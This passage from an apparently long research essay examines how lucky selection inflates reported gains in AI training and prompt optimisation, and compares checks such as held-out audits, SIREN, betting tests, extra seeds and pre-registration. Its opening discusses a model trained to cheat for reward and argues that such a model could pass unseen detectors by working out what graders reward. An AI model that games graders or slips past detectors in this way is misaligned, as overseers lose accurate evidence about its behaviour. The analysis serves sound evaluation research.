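To validate the measure, researchers applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

Reward-seeking is closer to an exploit than to a lucky mistake, so fresh questions and new seeds may not expose it. It also weakens MacDermott's case for checking, which depends on most misaligned models failing a detector that nobody trained them to pass. A reward-seeking model could pass a detector it has never encountered by working out what the grader rewards. A lab comparing interventions on such a model might then adopt the one that best teaches the model what graders reward.

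However, the main evidence comes from a single training run, and vigji got a negative result for Olmo 3 using the same method. Some training runs evidently favor reward-seeking more than others.

### Copying what seems to work

Labs also learn from one another's successes. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) explores how this kind of learning affects a research community, using 2,301 computer simulations. Each simulated scientist collects data from an artificial world that contains some regular patterns and a lot of noise, then fits a small neural network to the data as its theory. Scientists whose theories fit poorly tend to copy parts of others' theories. A setting called success bias controls how strongly they prefer the theories that seem to fit best.

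Because Louis and Dubova had built the world themselves, they could compare how good a theory looked to its owner with how well it predicted new data. The scientists overestimated their theories whatever their copying strategy, and the overestimates grew with success bias and with the complexity of the world. Communities that copied apparent winners discarded bad theories efficiently but explored fewer alternatives and failed to find better ones. When the scientists adjusted their copying to make their theories look as successful as possible, the theories' real performance fell.

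The simulated scientists judged their theories on the same data they had used to fit them, a mistake that a competent lab avoids. The automated researchers, by contrast, found methods that held up on new tests, even though they copied each other freely and 98% of their methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In a comparison with one run of each kind, removing the shared forum lowered their sycophancy score from 23.3% to 17.1%. On two failures, they switched to a different kind of training once it began to score better, so early success hadn't stopped them from changing methods.

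Copying may still have kept the agents from finding better methods. Chen and colleagues ran two more agents that could try only methods that a judge model rated as novel. Their best methods matched or beat the earlier ones on the benchmarks. On Petri, the novel method was much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. Two cases are too few to show how much a lab should explore, but the ordinary search had missed the better method for power seeking.

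### What labs don't publish

Very little is public about the safety interventions that labs try and discard. Chen and colleagues are an exception because their agents had to describe each method before seeing its result, so the record includes the failures. Most of that record concerns small models and searches lasting a few days. When a lab announces an intervention that worked, outsiders usually can't tell how many others it tried first. If the ideas are correlated, the chance that the winner works can be 50% or 10%, depending on that number.

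No well-documented public case shows a lab adopting a safety intervention because of a lucky test and then building later safeguards around it. That this has happened is inferred from the statistics of small tests and rare successes, and from lucky choices in other settings, such as the web agent that kept reusing its road-distance trick. It is plausible, but nobody outside the labs can say how often it happens. The labs may not know either, since finding out would mean training a model without a safeguard that seems to work.

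## Which checks detect lucky choices, and what they cost

Retraining a model without a safeguard can show whether the safeguard works, but it takes a lot of compute. Many other checks take far less, though each answers only part of the question. For example, a hundred extra test answers can show that a gain was smaller than reported, but not whether a rejected candidate would have been better.

### Is the gain real?

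The simplest check is to score the starting version and the winner on items that played no part in the selection. Hu and Tang tried this on their instruction-rewriting loops. A loop with 16 selection items, four candidates per round and 20 rounds needs up to 1,280 evaluations, where one evaluation is one answer to one item. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused items takes another 128, a tenth of that maximum. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of the reported gain, in percentage points, for three sizes of selection set.

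| How the gain is estimated | Extra evaluations | 16 selection items | 64 selection items | 256 selection items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own scores | 0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| The loop's scores, shrunk | 0 | 10.7 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| 16 unused items | 32 | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| 64 unused items | 128 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 128 unused items | 256 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

In the loops with 16 selection items, the 64-item audit removed an average overstatement of 10.8 points and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. But the true gain in those loops averaged only 6.2 points, so a single audit often can't show whether a loop produced any real improvement. In the loops with 256 selection items, the audit was less accurate than the loop's own scores because, although it was unbiased, it used only a quarter as many items.

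Greater precision takes many more evaluations. If the pattern in these figures holds, the audit would need about 440 unused items to reduce its own error to 2 points. That would take 880 evaluations, more than two thirds of the number the smallest loops used for the search.

A check should score the starting version as well as the winner. When the prompt optimizer MIPROv2 used 16 selection items on TREC, the winner's score was only 0.2 points too high on average. The reported gain was still 5.5 points too high, because the original instruction happened to score too low on those items.

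If developers respond to an audit by picking a different candidate, the audit items become part of the selection set.

Shrinking the scores needs no new evaluations. The loop multiplies each winner's measured lead over the other candidates by the share that is probably real, which is the h² of the earlier model. It can estimate that share from its own logs by comparing the spread of the candidates' scores with the spread expected from chance. In the loops with 16 selection items, this removed nearly all of the average overstatement, but the corrected gains in individual settings were still off by between −8.5 and +5.8 points. When a loop reuses its items, the incumbent's luck shifts every candidate's measured gain by the same amount, so comparing the candidates with one another can't reveal the shift.

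Developers who want to reuse held-out items many times can limit how much they learn each time. The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, puts a program between the developers and those items. If a candidate scores about the same on the selection set and the held-out set, the program returns only the selection-set score, which reveals very little about the held-out items. If the two scores differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, and it allows only a limited number of these answers. The noise hides small differences, so the method needs a large held-out set and would help little with 64 items. Hu and Tang cite the method but did not test it in their loops.

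Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method called SIREN for putting error bars on a tuned system's performance. After the search ends, the developers freeze a shortlist of candidates and set aside a separate pool of items. SIREN splits this pool in half in ten different ways. For each split, the scores on one half determine each candidate's weight, and the scores on the other half go into the estimate. SIREN averages the ten results and calculates the uncertainty from each item's influence on both the weights and the scores, so nobody has to rerun the search.

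Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on math and law questions, using two search methods. The top candidate's score exceeded their reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. On math questions with random search, the top score correctly showed whether the tuned prompt beat the default in 21 of 44 cases, while SIREN did so in 42.

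This comparison favors SIREN because the reference value uses SIREN's own weights, which barely distinguish good candidates from bad ones. A candidate with 40% accuracy gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one with 30%. The estimate is therefore close to the average of the whole shortlist, but most developers would deploy the top scorer. Some of the apparent overstatement is probably a real difference between the winner and the average candidate, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their figures can combine this difference with actual overstatement. Weights that favor the top scorers more strongly would better match what developers do, but they make the error bars less reliable when candidates are nearly tied.

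### Should this change be kept?

An audit at the end doesn't stop a loop from adopting harmful changes along the way. Hu and Tang therefore compared plain keep-if-better, which accepts any candidate with a higher measured score, with three stricter rules:

- Select-then-confirm picks the best candidate on half of the items and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
- The Bayes gate estimates each candidate's true gain, using pilot runs to judge how often proposals help, and accepts the best candidate if both its estimated and its measured gain are positive.
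- McNemar's test considers only the items that exactly one of the two versions gets right. It accepts the candidate if it wins more of these than chance would easily explain.

The Bayes gate did well on isolated decisions with fresh items. With 16 items, the average keep-if-better decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average decision by the gate raised it by 0.28. But the gate was no better at filtering out harmful changes, which made up 59% of the changes it accepted, compared with 58% under keep-if-better. It did less damage mainly because it accepted a change in only 8% of decisions, while keep-if-better accepted one in 44%.

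Over complete runs, even that advantage disappeared. These are the average held-out gains with 16 selection items, in percentage points:

| Task and model size | Keep-if-better | Select-then-confirm | Bayes gate | McNemar's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 13.7 | 15.8 | 12.4 | 6.3 |
| TREC, 7B | 14.0 | 7.6 | 11.5 | 1.8 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | −0.6 | −2.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.5 | 1.1 | −4.3 | 0.0 |

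Across the four settings, select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below keep-if-better, and the Bayes gate ended 2.1 points below it. Neither difference is statistically clear, but the results make a large benefit from either check unlikely. The gate did worst on GSM8K, where its estimates came from a single pilot run.

A strict test gives up more when good proposals are common than when there is little to gain. McNemar's test at the 5% level gave up 7.4 points on TREC with the small model and 12.3 with the larger one. With 16 items, a candidate that loses none of the disputed items has to win at least five of them, and one that loses a single item has to win at least seven. In 16 runs on TREC, the test accepted three rewrites, compared with 41 under keep-if-better. On Banking77, where good rewrites were rare, it accepted none and avoided the small loss under keep-if-better.

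Lock-in may explain why the stricter rules helped with single decisions but not over whole runs. When items are reused, the incumbent's lucky score already makes it hard to replace, and a stricter rule makes it harder. Hu and Tang consider this possible but did not isolate the cause.

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) reports better results with a test based on betting. The test starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and goes through the items that only one of the two versions gets right. The stake grows by half when the new version is right and shrinks by half when the old one is. If the stake reaches 20, the loop accepts the change. If a change doesn't help, the bets are fair at best, so the stake has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The loop can therefore stop as soon as the stake reaches 20 without raising the risk of a false acceptance.

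In one experiment, Shawn planted a harmful instruction in a model's prompt, so that removing it would bring a very large gain. Keep-if-better made three or more changes per run, and 30 to 42% of them brought no improvement on fresh questions. PACE made one change per run, always the right one, and used about 18% fewer evaluations. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items led to equally good choices.

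In another experiment, the model's answers varied randomly and no large improvement was available. Keep-if-better still adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE adopted almost none. Under keep-if-better, the weakest model lost 4.9 points.

The planted improvement was worth more than 50 points, so any strict test could easily detect it. When Shawn reduced it to about 18 points, keep-if-better captured all of it and PACE captured 14 points. Even smaller gains are harder to detect because, although eight straight wins are enough for acceptance, each loss cancels more than one win. A new version therefore has to win about 63% of the items on which the two versions disagree for its stake to grow in the long run. If they disagree on a fifth of the items, that is a gain of about 5 points. A longer test won't reliably detect gains smaller than that unless the bets are smaller too.

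This explains much of the difference between the two sets of results. On TREC, the loops often improved through several moderate gains, which a strict test tends to reject. In Hu and Tang's replay of single decisions, with 16 items, PACE avoided the losses of keep-if-better only because it accepted almost nothing. With 128 items, PACE gained slightly less per decision than keep-if-better.

PACE's guarantee also applies to one candidate at a time. If a loop tests a hundred useless changes, it may still accept about five. Hu and Tang point out that picking the best of several candidates before the test, or reusing the items in later rounds, invalidates even the guarantee for a single decision.

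### When the incumbent's luck is useful

A checkpoint that won partly by luck can also help developers avoid bad updates. Suppose they pick the best of three checkpoints on 256 items, then train it further and want to test whether this helped. On fresh items, they have to run both versions, so 256 evaluations cover only 128 items. If they reuse the selection items, they already have the old checkpoint's answers, so 256 evaluations cover all 256 items.

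Reusing those items makes a useless update less likely to pass, because the old checkpoint won partly by being lucky on them, which makes the new version look worse by comparison. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) proves that, on reused items, a version of McNemar's test accepts a useless or harmful update at most 5% of the time, however similar the checkpoints' mistakes are.

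The proof assumes that the items are independent draws from the same source, that each answer is either right or wrong, and that the old checkpoint won by having the highest score. It also assumes that the developers fixed the recipe for the extra training without looking at the selection items. The proof therefore doesn't cover the common practice of studying a model's mistakes on those items and training it to fix them. The guarantee applies to a single update, so errors can still build up over a long series of updates.

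Chen and Li tested the method on Banking77 and on a task where models produce inflected forms of words. Half the updates came from a sound training recipe, and half from recipes that tend to cause forgetting or overfitting.

| Task and rule | Sound recipe: accepted | Risky recipes: accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77, reused and fresh items allowed | 22 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 79.0% |
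| Banking77, fresh items only | 21 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 78.8% |
| Banking77, keep-if-better | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 79.5% |
| Word forms, reused and fresh items allowed | 26 of 32 | 1 of 32 | 62.0% |
| Word forms, fresh items only | 28 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 62.3% |
| Word forms, keep-if-better | 32 of 32 | 4 of 32 | 62.8% |

Keep-if-better had the highest accuracy on both tasks, as it often did in Hu and Tang's loops. It accepted every sound update, which more than made up for the few bad ones it also accepted. But it offers no protection in a less favorable case, because it would accept a third to half of the updates that have no effect.

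The old checkpoint's lucky score made updates look 1.1 to 1.8 points worse than they were, so a check that reuses the selection items can reject good updates. Chen and Li's approximation suggests that reuse helps when this penalty is less than about 0.29 times the true gain, if the evaluation budget equals the number of selection items. With a penalty of 1.2 points, the true gain would have to be at least about 4 points. When gains exceed 10 points, the check with reused items and the fresh audit both accept nearly all updates, so the extra items hardly matter. In a retrospective comparison of 112 updates that all helped, the check with reused items accepted 99 and the fresh audit accepted 86.

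Reuse saves more evaluations when the audit can stop early, as it can once the update has done so badly that the remaining items can't change the decision. On Banking77, stopping early would have saved 96 of 256 evaluations with reused items and 48 with fresh ones. Chen and Li calculated these savings from complete records and did not measure time or money.

### Which part did the work?

A winner can be better than its predecessor and still contain parts that do nothing or cause harm. For example, Zhang and Zhao gave their model-search program, Orcetra, a new step that combined several models, then reran the regression datasets. When they merged the new results with the old ones, Orcetra's share of wins rose from 57.1% to 61.2%. But the new step had never produced a winning model, and Orcetra's own scores were unchanged on 117 of the 131 datasets. The competing tools had done worse because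 the computer was busier during the rerun.

Developers can test an inherited part by removing it and leaving everything else alone. This is easy with written instructions and notes. For the web agent that estimated road distances with the haversine formula, they could delete the saved lesson and rerun the map tasks. If a flaw is in the model's weights, they usually have to retrain the model without the data or reward they suspect caused it.

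Removing a part can also show that it did nothing. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* describes experiments that altered the experience agents had saved, across four methods and 13 models. The agents consistently relied on raw records of earlier attempts, but they often ignored or misread condensed lessons, even when those lessons were the only experience available. A lesson can therefore be present during many successes without contributing to any of them.

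Removing parts one at a time has two weaknesses. If a prompt contains ten accepted edits, the developers have to score ten reduced versions. Chance will also make some removals look helpful. Even if all ten edits were useless, the luckiest removal would seem to help by about 1.5 standard errors, assuming independent errors, and deleting that edit would be another choice based on luck.

The other problem is that parts interact. If two edits each add an instruction to check arithmetic, removing either one may change nothing, even though removing both would hurt performance. In the GPT-4o update, by contrast, the changes looked good separately but not together. Developers can detect some interactions by switching each part on or off at random in every run. Each run then provides evidence about all the parts, although detecting interactions still takes many runs.

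Developers should also retest the incumbent, because a lucky stored score can keep out better candidates. In a loop with four candidates per round, adding the incumbent to each test increases the number of evaluations by a quarter, and each test needs new items. Retesting only the incumbent and a few near misses at the end takes far fewer evaluations, but by then later changes may depend on the wrong choice.

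### How many seeds are enough

Training luck requires a different check, because scoring the same trained model on more questions doesn't show how another run would have turned out. Suppose a lab wants to know whether a new setting improves accuracy by 1 point, and runs with different seeds have a standard deviation of 2 points. With n runs for each setting, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 2√(2/n). For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

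n = 2 × (2.8 × 2 / 1)² ≈ 63.

The lab would need about 63 runs per setting, or 126 altogether. With only three runs per setting, the better setting would have the lower average 27% of the time.

Detecting a larger effect takes far fewer runs, and five or six per setting would be enough for a 4-point improvement. Pairing runs that use the same seed can also help, if the shared seed gives both settings similar luck. If the difference within each pair had a standard deviation of only 1 point, about ten pairs would be enough to detect a 1-point effect.

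Running even a few seeds can show that a method is unstable. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on its own solutions to math problems. When they kept only solutions with the right answer, accuracy rose with all three seeds, by 5.6 to 6.9 points. When they instead kept solutions that agreed with the majority of the model's answers, accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. A lab that had run only the first seed would have thought both methods worked.

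Xu and colleagues recommend at least three seeds. Three seeds are a reasonable minimum for finding unstable methods, but far too few to detect a 1-point gain under the assumptions above.

### Measuring a model that never changed

As a control, Xu and colleagues also put an untrained copy of the model through the same evaluations as the trained ones. The untrained copy could not improve, so any change in its results had to come from the measurement.

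With one answer per problem, the unchanged model appeared to learn six of 200 problems and forget nine. The answers were supposed to be deterministic, but they depended partly on which other requests the server was processing. Sending the requests one at a time reduced the number of changed results from 16 to four. When Xu and colleagues used 128 answers per problem instead, the unchanged model appeared to forget one problem and learn none.

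A common test for new abilities counts a problem as newly solvable if the original model never solved it in 128 attempts and the trained model solves it at least once. In one experiment, an unchanged model gained the ability to solve seven of 25 problems by this measure.

All seven had exactly one right answer in 128, so requiring two right answers seemed to eliminate the problem. But that result came from a single control comparison and was partly luck. Across 110 comparisons among 11 evaluations of the unchanged model, 5.8% of the unsolved problems still counted as newly solvable under the stricter rule.

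Xu and colleagues estimate that a control of this kind needs about nine independent evaluations before its results stabilize. A study that compares several training methods can get these at almost no extra cost, because each training run starts with an evaluation of the same untrained model. The control that exposed the false learning and forgetting cost them $27, while the extra training seeds cost $282.

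The control can also confirm that a change is real. On a set of 1,163 problems near the limit of the model's ability, training on right answers raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model lost 106 problems that it had usually solved before. The unchanged model typically lost eight over a comparable series of evaluations, so the training did real damage even though it raised the average. The set was designed to make such losses visible, so 106 isn't a normal rate.

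Testing an unchanged model can't detect a lucky training run, because the model isn't trained again. To check a search for luck, developers could run it on candidates that are no better than the incumbent and see how much progress it appears to make. Shawn's experiment in which no large improvement was available was close to this.

### Does it hold elsewhere?

Researchers choose among analyses as well as among models. If they try several ways of measuring success and report the most favorable, the published result is also subject to the winner's curse. Pre-registration reduces this bias by requiring them to write down their hypotheses and tests before seeing the results.

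Hu and Tang's plan for their main study listed five hypotheses and was ready 13 minutes before the first run. The results fully supported none of them. Even the drop in inflation was not statistically significant on Banking77. Without a plan, they could easily have presented the larger held-out gains on TREC as their main prediction and left out the rest.

Hu and Tang also list where they departed from the plan. For instance, they finished the analysis script ten minutes after the runs started, when 16 of 336 were complete. Pre-registration uses almost no computing, but it can't correct a bad test that the researchers planned in advance.

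Their study was also an outside check on PACE. Shawn had found that keep-if-better could make a model worse when no real improvement was available. Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in their exploratory runs but not in the pre-registered ones. Keep-if-better can clearly accept useless changes, but it is less certain how often this leads to a lasting loss.

Complete logs, including failed attempts, show outsiders how many candidates the winner was chosen from. Zhang and Zhao could measure how much selection had inflated their results because they recorded every candidate's test score. Hu and Tang lost the saved states of some GEPA runs when they gave up their rented servers, but they rebuilt the results from the logs. Storage can be a minor obstacle. Xu and colleagues' full records take up about 15 gigabytes, so they published counts for each problem and offer the full records on request.

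Such precautions still seem uncommon in research on self-improving AI. Hu and Tang cite a 2026 audit in which L. Arce examined 41 papers on self-improving language-model agents and found that researchers often omit controls needed to support their conclusions. According to the audit's title, most of the papers "fail two or more evaluation traps". Most of the reported improvements could still be real, since a method can work even if the study of it was weak.

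Testing on unused items from the same benchmark doesn't help if the benchmark is faulty. *The Limits of Prompt Based Self Improvement in Language Model Agents* examined 74 tasks that agents often failed on a benchmark called Toolathlon. Its reports identified problems with the benchmark in all 74 tasks, and also mistakes by the agent in 35. The researchers selected tasks with many failures, so these figures don't show how common such faults are across the benchmark. But an agent that learns from scores on faulty tasks may learn the wrong lesson, and other items with the same faults would appear to confirm it.

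Outside replication is the broadest check, because another team may use different code, data and models. It can confirm that an effect is real but also show that it is much weaker on other models, as happened in the attempt to reproduce OpenAI's training for beneficial traits. Replication is expensive, and it can still miss a problem if both teams rely on the same benchmark or the same kind of grader.

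### What each check catches, misses and costs

| Check | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring the start and the winner on unused items | Overstated gains | Better candidates that lost; exploits | 128 evaluations for an error of about 6 points |
| Shrinking scores | Average overstatement | Luck that affects all candidates equally; exploits | No extra evaluations |
| Reusable holdout | Gradual adaptation to the held-out items | Small differences; exploits | A large held-out set |
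| SIREN | Overstated gains, with error bars | Whether the top scorer is the best candidate; exploits | A separate pool of items, scored for the whole shortlist |
| Stricter acceptance rules | Harmful changes with lucky scores | Exploits; harmful interactions with later changes | Up to 12 points of lost gain on TREC |
| Reusing the old checkpoint's answers | Useless updates with lucky scores | Exploits; errors that build up over many updates | Half as many evaluations per reused item, but some good updates rejected |
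| More seeds | Lucky training runs | Exploits and biases that recur in every run | About 126 runs to detect a 1-point effect |
| Removing one part at a time | Useless or harmful parts | Interacting parts; exploits that the test rewards | A new score for each part, or a new training run |
| Retesting the incumbent | Lock-in | Exploits; flaws that the challengers share | A quarter more evaluations with four candidates, plus new items |
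| Testing an unchanged model | Changes caused by measurement alone | Lucky training runs; exploits | $27 in one study, and sometimes nothing |
| Pre-registration and complete logs | Analyses chosen for their results; unreported failures | Blind spots in the planned tests | Planning time and storage |
| Outside replication | Results that depend on one team's setup | Blind spots that both teams share | Repeating much of the original work |
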